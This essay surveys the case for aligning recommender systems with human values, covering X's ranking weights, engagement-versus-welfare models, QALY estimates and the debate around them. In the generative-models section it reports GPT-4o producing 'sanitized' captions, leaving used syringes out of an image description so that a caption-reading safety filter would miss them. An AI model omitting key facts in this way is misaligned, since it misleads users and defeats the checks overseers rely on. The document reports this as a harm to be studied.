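# The case for aligning recommender systems with human values

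## How a recommender system decides what a person sees

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person from a pool too large to look through. Such systems fill social media feeds, line up the next video or song, pick the stories in a news app and arrange the products in an online shop. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) trace modern recommenders to the collaborative filtering of the 1990s. Most recommenders still find patterns across users, such as "people who liked this also liked that". Unlike a search engine, a recommender often works without a query, which is useful for news because people cannot search for an event they have not heard of.

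Content moderation removes items that break a platform's rules, and the recommender orders what remains. On social media, the recommender is only one part of the platform. As Stray and colleagues point out, the effects of social media also depend on how a platform displays posts, which buttons it offers and what people choose to share, and researchers have trouble separating the effects of these from those of the ranking.

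Most large recommenders rely on *personalisation*, which means using data about people to choose different items for each of them. The data include what a person has posted or interacted with and sometimes, according to AFP's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), their age, job, location and marital status. Personalised feeds are usually compared with a *chronological feed*, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, with no predicted ranking. A chronological feed is simple but not neutral, because accounts that post more often take up more of it.

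*Exposure* means what a person sees on the screen, whether or not they act on it. *Engagement* means the actions a platform can record, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. If someone reads an upsetting post and scrolls on without reacting, they have been exposed to it, but the platform records only a few seconds of viewing time as engagement.

### From millions of posts to a few dozen

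X, formerly Twitter, offers an unusually detailed view of a large recommender system. In August 2026 the company published much of the code behind "For You", its default feed, including the numbers that set the ranking. Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, quotes the company's stated aim of letting people judge "whether the system is fair". Readers commenting under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* objected that no outsider can confirm that X runs the code it published. One expected the general design to be genuine but not the adjustable settings. That caution seems sensible, so the order of the steps below is probably reliable, but the exact numbers should be read as X's own account.

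The system first gathers candidates. X (2026) describes two main sources in the documentation for its code. A store called Thunder holds recent posts and supplies those from accounts the user follows. For posts by everyone else, a model called Phoenix converts the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, all of the same length. It then retrieves the posts whose lists best match the user's, as measured by the dot product (the sum of the products of corresponding entries). Filters discard duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts or containing words that the user has blocked or muted.

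*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walk-through of the August code, gives the number of posts at each stage. One request gathers a few thousand candidates, scoring narrows them to 50, and 35 reach the feed. The extra 15 are there to replace posts that later safety checks remove. The search for strangers' posts depends on the user's past engagement, so some posts are selected by engagement before any ranking happens. Changing the ranking cannot add a post that was never a candidate.

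Phoenix then estimates how likely the user is to take each of a list of actions on each candidate post. The documentation accompanying a May 2026 release lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, watching a video and following the author, as well as muting, blocking and reporting. By August, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the model made about sixty predictions per post, some of them quantities such as seconds of viewing. Phoenix scores every post separately, so a post's predictions do not depend on which other posts are in the batch.

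The system then has to turn many predictions into one ranking. It multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds the results:

score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ × P(action k | user u, item i)

In this formula, u is the user, i is the item, P(action k | user u, item i) is the predicted probability that the user will take action k on the item, and wₖ is the weight on that action. Σₖ means "add up over all the actions". Ordering items this way, by the engagement they are likely to get from the user, is called *engagement-based ranking*.

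Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report whose title translates as "Copying a link is worth 40 times a like", lists the weights in the August release. These are some of them:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Share (ordinary) | 2 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
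| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the probability that this viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already done so. Soon after the release, people misread the last row and began to claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), and X added a note to the code to correct them. X puts the average probability of a report at less than a thousandth of the probability of a like, so a report needs a very large weight to affect the score at all. If a post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.01% chance of a report, the like adds 0.05 to its score and the report subtracts about 0.023.

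The model learns its predictions from data, so X's claim to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system may be true of them. But people at the company choose the weights, which are constants in a settings file, and change them often. When Twitter first released ranking code in 2023, a reply counted for 27 retweets and a like for half of one, so a reply carried 54 times the weight of a like, according to a reading that *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reproduces. In August 2026 the ratio was 10. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that the 2023 file had changed once since its release. More recently, Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's running commentary on the code, recorded a change in the weight on "not interested" from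 −43.2 in August to −55.72 about three months later, while the weight on a like stood at 0.708.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes, in order, the adjustments the code makes after summing a post's score. The code moves negative totals into a narrow band just above zero, below all other posts. It can raise one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, to give newcomers a chance. It reduces the scores of repeated posts by one author, so that the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, with a floor of 25%. It multiplies by 0.75 the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and of replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. A last pass gives up a little score to keep similar posts from crowding together. Safety checks and ad placement can still remove or move posts after that.

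Some adjustments change the weights themselves. In July 2026 Nikita Bier of X announced a change to show people's posts more often to their "mutuals", meaning accounts that follow each other. Bier explained in a post, reproduced in Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026), that friends had been appearing too rarely in people's replies. In the August code, the change adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts by mutuals, raising it from 5 to 20. The bonus reflects a judgement by somebody at X that conversation between acquaintances was worth more than the formula had allowed.

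### A worked example

Suppose a platform counts only three actions and gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a share 5 (all figures here are invented). It has two posts to rank for one user: a tutorial on fixing a bicycle and an insult aimed at a rival political party.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(share) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.30 |
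| Insult | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.75 |

The insult ranks first by a wide margin, although the user is twice as likely to like the tutorial. Its entire lead comes from replies, and the formula cannot distinguish a grateful reply from a furious one. A discount like the one X applies to strangers' posts would only lower the insult's score to 0.56.

Now suppose the platform also asks a sample of users, "Was this worth your time?", and trains a model to predict the answer for everyone else. Call the prediction v, on a scale from 0 to 1, and add it to the score with a weight λ (the Greek letter lambda):

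score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ × P(action k | user u, item i) + λ × v(u, i)

Let v be 0.7 for the tutorial and 0.2 for the insult. The tutorial then scores 0.30 + 0.7λ and the insult scores 0.75 + 0.2λ. The scores are equal when 0.5λ = 0.45, which gives λ = 0.9, so the tutorial ranks higher only when λ is greater than 0.9. At λ = 1, for instance, the tutorial scores 1.00 and the insult scores 0.95.

Besides adding a survey, a platform could reverse the order by cutting the reply weight from 10 to below 1, but that would also bury every post that starts a good discussion. It could also use negative signals. With X's August weights for likes, replies and ordinary shares, the tutorial scores 0.14 and the insult 0.365. Since "not interested" has a weight of −43.2, the insult would lose its lead if the user were about half a percentage point more likely to tap that button on the insult than on the tutorial.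 Whether a feed that counts engagement favours insults therefore depends on its weights and on how people behave, both of which need to be measured.

### Three meanings of "what people want"

Platforms often defend engagement-based ranking by saying it gives people what they want. That phrase can mean at least three things. A *revealed preference* is what a person's behavior suggests they want. If the user keeps replying to insults, their revealed preference is for insults. A *stated preference* is what a person says they want when asked, and the term v in the example is a prediction of one. A *reflective preference* is what a person would endorse after thinking it over with good information.

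What a person does, what they say about it, and what they would conclude on further thought can differ even within one evening. Someone argues with strangers until midnight, says in a survey that it was a waste of time, and might on further thought decide that one argument in ten was worth having. A platform can log the arguing and ask the survey question, but it has to estimate from other evidence what the person would conclude on further thought.

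A platform records a tap on "not interested" like any other action, but the tap is close to a statement of what the person wants. Ziv Epstein, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote a study of X's feed, told 404 Media that the feed is optimised for engagement but that kinds of engagement differ (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). Engagement is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that a platform optimises in place of what matters, and a proxy can stop tracking what matters when it is optimised heavily. *Recommender alignment* means making recommendations fit the goals of users, designers and society, and not only the recorded metric.

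### How to read the evidence

The evidence on recommenders comes in four main kinds, each supporting a different sort of claim. One kind is mathematical models and simulations, which researchers use to work out what follows from stated assumptions. The worked example is a very small model of this kind. It proves that a scoring rule can put a less-liked post first, but doesn't show how often that happens on any real platform.

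An *audit* measures what a deployed recommender system shows people, usually against a baseline such as a chronological feed. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of X's feed which found that the algorithm wrongly treated outrage as a sign of interest. An audit is good evidence of what people were shown, but it does not by itself establish that this exposure changed anyone's opinions or mood.

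Claims about such changes should be tested with a randomised experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to different feeds, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance, and then compare them. If a lasting difference is larger than chance would produce, the feed caused it. But the experiment shows this only for the people, weeks and outcomes it covered. Moving a few thousand users to another feed also leaves everyone else's feed unchanged, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if a whole country switched and people who post began to write for the new ranking.

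Company records, such as released code, internal studies and court exhibits, are the best source on what a firm knew, measured and chose. They are also selective, because somebody decided which documents to publish, leak or demand. X's weights, for example, show what the company says it rewards, but without the users' data nobody can work out from them what a given person saw.

Researchers often report the results of experiments in *standard deviations*. A standard deviation measures how much people typically vary. On many scales, about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. To express an effect in this unit, researchers divide the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation. If life satisfaction on a ten-point scale has a standard deviation of 2 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 0.2 points, enough to move a person from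 the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. That is a small change for one person, and probably too small to notice.

A small effect can still matter across a large population. If a measure of distress follows a bell curve and everyone's score rises by 0.1 standard deviations, the share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average grows from about 2.3% to 2.9%, an increase of roughly a quarter. Small effects are also hard to detect. A simple experiment needs about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual significance threshold, so an effect of this size may well exist even if a study of 200 people finds none.

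## The argument for alignment and the harms it names

Advocates of recommender alignment usually argue for one part of it at a time, such as protecting users from clickbait or treating musicians fairly. Put together, their arguments rest on six premises:

1. Recommender systems shape what a very large number of people see.
2. What people see affects what they feel, believe and do.
3. The metric a recommender optimises departs from what people value.
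4. That departure leaves users or other people worse off than a different ranking would.
5. Companies could build better recommenders at a cost they can bear.
6. Those who run recommenders are responsible for harm they could avoid.

People draw a weak conclusion from these premises, that companies should reduce the harm personalisation does, and a strong one, that they should build recommenders that actively serve human values. A video platform might reduce harm by no longer recommending dieting videos to a user who seems to have an eating disorder. To serve that user's values, it would also have to work out what they would be glad to have watched.

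Premises 1 and 2 imply that recommenders matter, but do not show whether they do good or harm. Most of the factual dispute is over premise 4, which compares current feeds with better ones. Someone can gain from a feed overall and still be worse off than with a better one, so evidence that people like having a recommender does not refute the premise. Evidence that heavy users are unhappy does not prove it, because unhappiness may lead people to use feeds more. Premise 6 is a moral claim, so no experiment can settle it.

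### How the case developed

In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Vendrov and Nixon made the case to effective altruists, who try to find where money and work do the most good. They defined alignment as any work that brings widely used recommenders closer to their users' values, above all to what users would want with more information and more time to think. One proposal was a feed that lets people state a goal, such as getting fit, and adjusts its recommendations to support it. Another was a monthly summary of how users had divided their time between politics, sport and entertainment, with a way to set the division they would prefer.

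In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) defined "the recommender alignment problem" by extending the general problem of value alignment in AI, which is to make a system act on the values of the person or organisation it works for. Under their definition, a recommender should act on the values of users, system designers and society as a whole.

Including society changes what counts as success. By the 2019 definition, a driving directions app does well if it saves its users time by sending them through a quiet neighbourhood, even though this adds traffic for all the residents, including those who don't use the app.

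In *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges* (2020), the philosophers Milano, Taddeo and Floridi reviewed the research and found six areas of concern: inappropriate content, privacy, autonomy and personal identity, opacity, fairness, and social effects. Nearly all of this research evaluated recommenders from the viewpoint of the person receiving the recommendations, with little coverage of the interests of sellers and other providers, or of society.

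Milano and colleagues also asked whether each concern makes someone worse off or violates a right, and whether the harm is immediate or only a risk. They argue that exposing someone to a risk can wrong them even if no harm follows, just as a negligent doctor wrongs a patient who happens to recover. If so, premise 4 does not depend entirely on measured harm. The argument seems convincing for privacy, because storing people's viewing histories insecurely is objectionable even before anyone steals them. It helps less with political polarisation, because researchers disagree about whether recommenders create that risk.

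The broadest statement of the case is the 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues, whose authors came from Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC as well as from universities and civil society. They define values as what people consider important in life, and count as stakeholders everyone a design affects, including people who never use the product. The published version by Stray and colleagues lists 32 values under six themes:

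| Theme | Values listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3 | Control, agency |
| Well-being | 11 | Mental health, connection, entertainment |
| Legal and human rights | 7 | Privacy, free expression, fairness |
| Public discourse | 5 | Accuracy, diversity, tolerance |
| Safety | 1 | Safety and security |
| Societal values | 5 | Labour, tradition, environmental sustainability |

Stray and colleagues compiled the list by merging four existing collections, including one from a large BBC study of its users, and discussing the result with about 40 people at a workshop. Almost all the participants were based in the United States. The researchers expected this bias and added material from African philosophy, the feminist ethics of care, and other traditions.

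Stray and colleagues did not rank the 32 values on their list, many of which conflict. Free expression can make other users feel unsafe, for example, and a platform that protects privacy may have to avoid guessing that a user is ill, even when an early warning would help. They knew of no recommender design that would promote one of the values, "progress". The list is useful for checking what a design has overlooked, but a company that accepted every value on it would still not know how to order a feed.

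### Avoiding harm and doing good

Stray and colleagues argue that a company may not be able to stop at the weak conclusion, though it might prefer to because people agree more readily about harms than about values. A recommender has to optimise something, and a list of things to avoid does not give it an objective. A news recommender that never promotes falsehoods still needs a way to choose among thousands of true stories.

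This is only partly right. A company can keep its existing objective and subtract a penalty for predicted harm, much as X gives reports a large negative weight. The company then has to define the harm and set the size of the penalty, but it doesn't need a full account of what is good for people. Setting the penalty is a value judgement, because it determines how much engagement the company will give up to avoid a given harm. The weak conclusion therefore requires some value judgements, but far fewer than the strong one.

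The 2021 paper by Stray and colleagues makes the more practical argument that companies tend to fix problems one at a time, often after they have spread, and that one repair can cause the next problem. Ranking by time spent instead of clicks, for example, may reduce clickbait but make the product more addictive. Companies are also likely to notice problems sooner when the problems affect their designers or the designers' friends. These are good reasons to look for harm systematically and consult more people, but they do not show that a company would be any better at defining what is good.

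The strong conclusion's one advantage is that it can survive without premise 4 if it rests on missed benefits. Even if today's feeds harmed nobody, a feed that taught people more or brought friends together might be worth building. But premise 6 would then have to include a duty to benefit people, and many would not accept that a company must improve its customers' lives, even if they agree that it must not injure them.

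Milano and colleagues offer some support for premise 6 when they write that "any recommendation is a nudging, and any nudging embeds values". If every ranking favours something, a company cannot escape responsibility by calling its own ranking neutral. It could let users decide through settings, but then users have to protect themselves, and those who understand the technology least are protected least. Most recommender controls also never attract more than a few per cent of users, according to Stray and colleagues.

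A commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, who worked on Netflix's recommender, questioned premise 3 and did not know what it would mean for the system to be misaligned. The commenter argued that people plainly prefer its suggestions to random ones, and that Netflix does well when people get what they are willing to pay for, because it earns money from subscriptions, not viewing time. If suggestions based on what people say they want led more of them to cancel, the commenter added, it would be hard to say which preference was the real one. Another commenter, who had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than the commenter wanted, suggested as a minimum standard that users should be better off because the recommender exists. Netflix may well meet that standard. The argument for alignment sets a higher one, since it compares a recommender with the best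 feasible alternative rather than with no recommender.

### Who bears the harm and how it arises

Users can spend time in ways they later regret, or see material that worsens an illness. They can also lose some control over how others classify them. Milano and colleagues give the example of a system that groups people by whether they "bought a novelty sweater", a category that may predict purchases well but means nothing to the people in it.

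Recommender systems can harm people who don't use them, such as the targets of abuse that a ranking spreads, or the residents of a formerly obscure place that recommendations fill with visitors. They can also harm the privacy of people who share little, because they learn from patterns across users and can build a fairly accurate profile of someone from other people's data.

The main harm to creators and sellers is lost exposure. A few stars tend to get most of the attention, and a musician or shop that is no longer recommended may lose income without learning why. The interests of creators and sellers can also conflict with those of users. For example, a shop that recommends unpopular items to clear its stock helps suppliers but gives customers less accurate suggestions.

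Some harms extend beyond a recommender's audience to the rest of society. If false claims about a vaccine lead enough viewers to refuse it, the disease can reach people who never saw the claims. Polarisation, if recommenders cause it, affects everyone who lives under the resulting government. Product recommendations can also increase consumption that damages the environment.

These harms arise by different routes, and only some of the routes need personalisation.

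| Route | How it works | Needs personalisation? | Who mainly bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting a vulnerability | The system learns what a particular person finds hard to resist and supplies it | Yes | That user |
| Amplification | The ranking gives harmful items more exposure than another ranking would | No | Users, people under attack, society |
| Popularity loop | Exposure brings clicks, which bring more exposure | No | Creators and sellers |
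| Narrowing loop | The feed adapts to a person's clicks, and the person's clicks adapt to the feed | Yes | That user, society |
| Incentives for creators | People who post learn what the ranking rewards and make more of it | No | Users, other creators, society |

One way to check the third column is to imagine that everyone gets the same feed, ordered by the engagement an average user would give each item. Insults that draw many angry replies and misleading headlines that draw many clicks would still rank high, so writers would have the same reason to produce them. Personalisation does add to these incentives, because it lets creators earn a living from small audiences that a common feed would never serve, such as people who want chess lessons or people who want conspiracy theories.

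A popularity loop can start from a lead of one play. Suppose two songs are equally good, and the song at the top of a chart gets 60 of every 100 plays while the other gets 40. Whichever song starts one play ahead will lead by about 200 after 1,000 plays. This happens without personalisation, since everyone sees the same chart. Milano and colleagues add that telling users an item is popular can strengthen the loop by making the item more desirable.

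Compulsive use is harder to place in the table. A system with data on one person's weaknesses can probably hold that person's attention longer than a general one. But Stray and colleagues cite research that found broadcast television addictive in a similar sense, even though broadcasters show everyone the same programme.

Personalisation can also prevent harm. If dieting videos are popular, a feed that is the same for everyone shows them to people with eating disorders too. A personalised feed could hide the videos from those people, although the system would have to infer that they are ill and perhaps override what they asked for. Stray and colleagues ask whether doing so would be reasonable or even obligatory, and leave the question open.

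The weak conclusion is about the harm personalisation does, so it covers less than many of its supporters may assume. It covers targeting and the narrowing loop. Complaints about outrage and clickbait are mostly about what the ranking rewards, and people would still have reason to make them if a platform switched to one popularity ranking for everyone.

### What generative models add

Companies now use generative models, AI systems that produce text or images, in recommenders that have no chatbot. The models write captions, expand search queries and predict what a new user might like. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi et al., 2025), by a team at the image-sharing company Pinterest, sets out the harms that can result.

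Older systems also cause some of these harms. A recommender can demean a group or assign someone the wrong identity, which Herlihy and colleagues call representational harm, or it can serve some groups worse than others, which they call quality-of-service harm. Generative models add new causes. When Herlihy and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to recommend clothes for a 25-year-old stock trader, it suggested men's clothes. They attribute such errors partly to training that rewards a model for being helpful, which can lead it to answer with unwarranted confidence.

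Instructions meant to prevent offence can also make the results worse. Herlihy and colleagues told the model not to mention sensitive attributes and asked it to expand the search "outfits for women 50+". It produced phrases such as "best fashion trends for professional settings", which left out the age and sex the user had given to get relevant clothes.

The paper uses the term "sanitization" for when a model gives a harmful input a cheerful description. In one test, GPT-4o received a photograph of rubbish that included used syringes, along with an instruction to use a positive tone where possible. It left out the syringes and wrote a caption inviting people to join a movement for a cleaner planet. Without that instruction, it described the syringes accurately. A safety filter that reads only the caption would find nothing wrong, so the instruction could make it easier for harmful images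 to reach users.

Herlihy and colleagues list two further problems. Models can invent facts, which is dangerous when the invention concerns a product's safety, and they can draw attention to the race or other group membership of people in an image when this is irrelevant to the task. Herlihy and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the categories, so the examples show that such failures can happen but not how often they reach users. The examples are relevant to premise 5, since in several of them the harm came from an attempt to do good.

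### What a 1% loss would amount to

Vendrov and Nixon tried to put a number on the harm to users. They noted that people spent about 1 billion hours a day on Facebook in 2017, over 1 billion on YouTube in 2019 and 140 million on Netflix in 2017. These add up to about 2.1 billion, and the authors took 2.4 billion as a rough total for all recommenders. They then assumed that an hour on a current recommender is 1% worse than an hour on an aligned one:

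2.4 billion hours a day ÷ 24 = 100 million person-days a day, or 100 million person-years a year

100 million person-years × 0.01 = 1 million quality-adjusted life years lost a year

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year of life in full health. Health economists use it to compare treatments, so an estimate in QALYs lets readers compare the harm from bad recommendations with the harm from diseases.

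The total number of hours has very probably grown since 2019. Suppose that 5 billion people now spend two hours a day on recommended material. That is 10 billion hours a day, or about 417 million person-years a year. The next table shows the annual loss in QALYs for both totals and several sizes of loss.

| Hours a day | 0.01% loss | 0.1% loss | 1% loss | 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 billion | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
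| 10 billion | 42,000 | 420,000 | 4.2 million | 42 million |

Updating the hours this way roughly quadruples the estimate. The assumed 1% loss matters far more, because nobody had measured it. Vendrov and Nixon called it conservative, but they also said the true total could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller than their estimate, or between 10,000 and 100 million QALYs a year. The loss would become a gain if people enjoyed an "aligned" feed less and got nothing else from it.

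A loss of 1% would also be very hard to detect. If it means a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale of well-being with a standard deviation of 2 points, the loss is 0.05 standard deviations, and a simple experiment would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding it. That is enough only if researchers ask people how they feel while they are using the feed. If researchers measure the whole day instead, and two of a person's sixteen waking hours are worse by that amount while the rest are unchanged, the average falls by only an eighth as much, and the experiment would need about 400,000 people in each group.

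The estimate leaves out effects on the rest of a person's life, such as lost sleep or damaged friendships, which Vendrov and Nixon thought were probably larger. If they were right, researchers should look for those effects, which may be big enough to measure, before refining the 1% estimate.

### Shah's objection and the authors' concession

The original essay stated that recommenders had produced "extremely addictive" software that harmed relationships, reduced people's ability to think and radicalised them politically. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, checked the four supporting links and described what he found in a comment under Vendrov and Nixon's essay. Two were news articles, and the third was a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, with no clear connection to damaged relationships. The fourth was a study of phones and thinking ability, but Shah saw no reason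 to blame recommenders for its result when the cause could just as easily be something else, such as email. He was not convinced that there was a major problem, or that there was none.

Shah then argued that the huge scale of recommenders is not in itself a reason to work on them. Without a clear problem to fix, nobody can be confident that a change would help, and a mistake would do as much harm as a success would do good. Suppose a change has probability p of producing a benefit of size G and otherwise does equal harm. Its expected value is (2p − 1) × G, which is zero at p = 0.5 however large G is. Scale starts to matter once there is some reason to expect improvement. At p = 0.55, the expected value is a tenth of G, or 100,000 QALYs a year if G were 1 million.

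A co-author accepted that the evidence was weak and acknowledged this in a note added to the essay in October 2021, but maintained there that the main argument did not strongly depend on the harms. In the same exchange, the co-author defended three changes as likely to do good even if recommenders caused no particular problem: optimising for what people think of their choices afterwards, letting people instruct a feed in ordinary language, and opening recommenders to researchers.

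Shah replied with ways each could fail. The people whose judgements a company collects might differ from its other users, so that the feed steers everyone away from "mindless fun" that many of them wanted. People might use a language interface to ask for proof that their political opponents are terrible, and become more polarised than before. Researchers might find biases that embarrass the company into dropping its recommender. Shah invented these cases and did not claim they were likely, but they show that premise 5 needs evidence about particular changes. Companies can get some of this evidence by testing a change on a small group first, though only for the outcomes they measure.

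The concession weakens the essay's argument more than the note suggests. The 1% loss requires only that better feeds are possible, not that today's feeds are worse than having no feed. But the harms were the essay's only evidence that current and aligned recommenders differ, so without them the estimate of 1 million QALYs is based on a guess.

Shah also asked why outsiders should do better than the companies if profit and users' interests do not diverge. Vendrov and Nixon had anticipated a version of this question, and suggested that the research is too difficult and risky for one company to fund, and that competitors would share the benefits. They noted that Google neither invented nor funded AlexNet, a breakthrough in image recognition, but invested heavily once it had worked. They guessed that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could bring aligned recommenders three years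 closer.

By their own figures, that work would save 3 million QALYs for 30 to 150 person-years of research, or at least 20,000 QALYs per person-year. A return that large is a reason to doubt the inputs. They themselves gave their model about a 30% chance of being wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis, and Vendrov wrote of the final scores, "I have very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

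### Whether the work would help to align more capable AI

Vendrov and Nixon thought the strongest reason to work on aligning recommenders was that it might help align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In their view, both kinds of system have to learn complicated human goals from a limited number of considered judgements, explain themselves to people, ask people what they want, and withstand attack. Recommenders already face intelligence agencies and companies that try to manipulate them, with far more resources than any internal test team. Because recommenders have billions of users, researchers could find out quickly which ideas work.

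Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1% to 10% of the AGI alignment problem, though they could imagine 0.1% or 90%. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had estimated that doubling the effort on AI risk would reduce it by about 1%, and had put the scale of the problem at 3 billion QALYs a year. From these figures, Vendrov and Nixon estimated that aligning recommenders would reduce AI risk by 0.01% to 0.1%. That would be worth 300,000 to 3 million QALYs a year, roughly as much as their estimate of the direct benefit and at least as uncertain.

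They raised several doubts about their own argument. Companies might align recommenders anyway, in which case the effort would be better spent on other parts of AGI alignment. Well-behaved recommenders might lead people to trust more powerful systems, on which the same alignment methods no longer work. A company able to reduce anger in a feed could also increase it. And a partly aligned recommender might suppress feelings that people ought to have, such as anger at a government's failure to prepare for a hurricane.

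Shah answered that anyone whose main concern is AGI should work on whatever helps most with AGI, which is unlikely to be recommenders. Shah also doubted that the two problems were alike, because the central difficulty with AGI is a system that deliberately plans in unfamiliar situations. The author replied that a small but growing share of recommenders learn by trial and error to take a series of actions towards a goal. Shah thought that most of these systems merely repeat what has worked before.

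At least some methods have since moved in the opposite direction. The generative models that Herlihy and colleagues describe had already been trained on human preferences before companies put them into recommenders. The cheerful caption for the syringes resembles the partial alignment that Vendrov and Nixon worried about, because the model followed an instruction to be positive but left out the detail most important for a safety check.

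## What theory and simulation say about optimising for engagement

Premise 3, that the metric a recommender optimises departs from what people value, can be studied partly with mathematics. Researchers have modelled three ways this could happen: people may act against their own wishes, the metric may leave out something they care about, or the system may raise the metric by changing what they want. Each model depends on assumptions, and in several the assumptions largely determine the results.

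### Scrolling past the point of enjoyment

A hypothetical platform is choosing between two feeds. On feed A, a user continues after each item with probability 0.5, and each item is worth 1 point more to them than what they would otherwise be doing. On feed B, the probability is 0.9, and each item is worth 0.2 points less than the alternative. The expected number of items viewed is 1 ÷ (1 − the probability of continuing), so a user views an average of 2 items on feed A, for a welfare of +2, and 10 items on feed B, for a welfare of −2. If the platform maximises items viewed, it will choose B.

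Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why anyone would keep scrolling through a feed like B. They treat a user as two decision-makers. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one automatically. If it does not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. They count only the reflective self's benefit as welfare. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have hoped the host would take it away.

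The model has four quantities. An item is worth v on average while the user is still getting something out of the session, and the time it takes is worth W elsewhere. After each item, the user's real interest continues with probability q. The impulsive self is hooked with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". The results are:

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

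The first term in each line covers the part of the session that the user wanted. The second covers the part when only impulse keeps them there, during which they lose W per item.

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if the expected welfare is not negative. Users would foresee a loss from feed B and stay away, so the platform would get no views from B and would choose A. It would choose B only if people misjudged the feed or came across it without choosing to, as they might with a video embedded in another site.

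A version that does fit the model sets v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.5, and changes only the moreishness:

| Moreishness (p) | Expected items | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.667 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, p is the probability that an item tempts the user to keep scrolling on impulse. They prove that when only p varies, the feed with the most engagement leaves its users with a welfare of exactly zero. As p increases, engagement rises steadily and then drops to nothing, so a company watching session length would see it grow until users suddenly quit.

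A company also cannot tell from session length which kind of feed it has. An average of 3.5 items could come from the feed in the table with a p of 0.6, where welfare is 0.5, or from a feed with no moreishness and a q of about 0.71, where welfare is 3.5. The platform in this model is trying to maximise users' welfare, not profit, and goes wrong because it can see only what users do. Changing a company's business model would therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

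Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. When the most engaging feed differs from the best one for users, it is either more moreish or holds their interest for longer with less valuable items, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

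More compelling content can also be more valuable. Suppose an item's value is v = 2 + 2p, where p is its moreishness, with W and q as before. Welfare is then 2 at p = 0 and peaks at 3 when p = 0.5, so a platform that removed everything compelling would make its users worse off. Engagement peaks at a p of about 0.84, where welfare is again zero.

### What an incomplete metric does

Even people who never act on impulse could be badly served by a metric that omits something they value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine that maximises a metric based on only some of them. They prove that optimising the metric eventually pushes the person's welfare below any level one cares to name. The result needs these conditions:

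- The person prefers more of every attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the feasible states above any given level of welfare form a closed and bounded set. Diminishing returns can be enough to ensure this.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough for its loss to outweigh the gains elsewhere.
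- The machine optimises to the limit, and nobody changes the metric.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a recommender as their example. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The metric covers only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure. The table gives one possible path, with an invented starting point:

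| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Metric | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the metric and welfare rise together. Much of the loss in welfare comes from the last step of optimisation, which raises the metric by 1% but cuts welfare by 12%.

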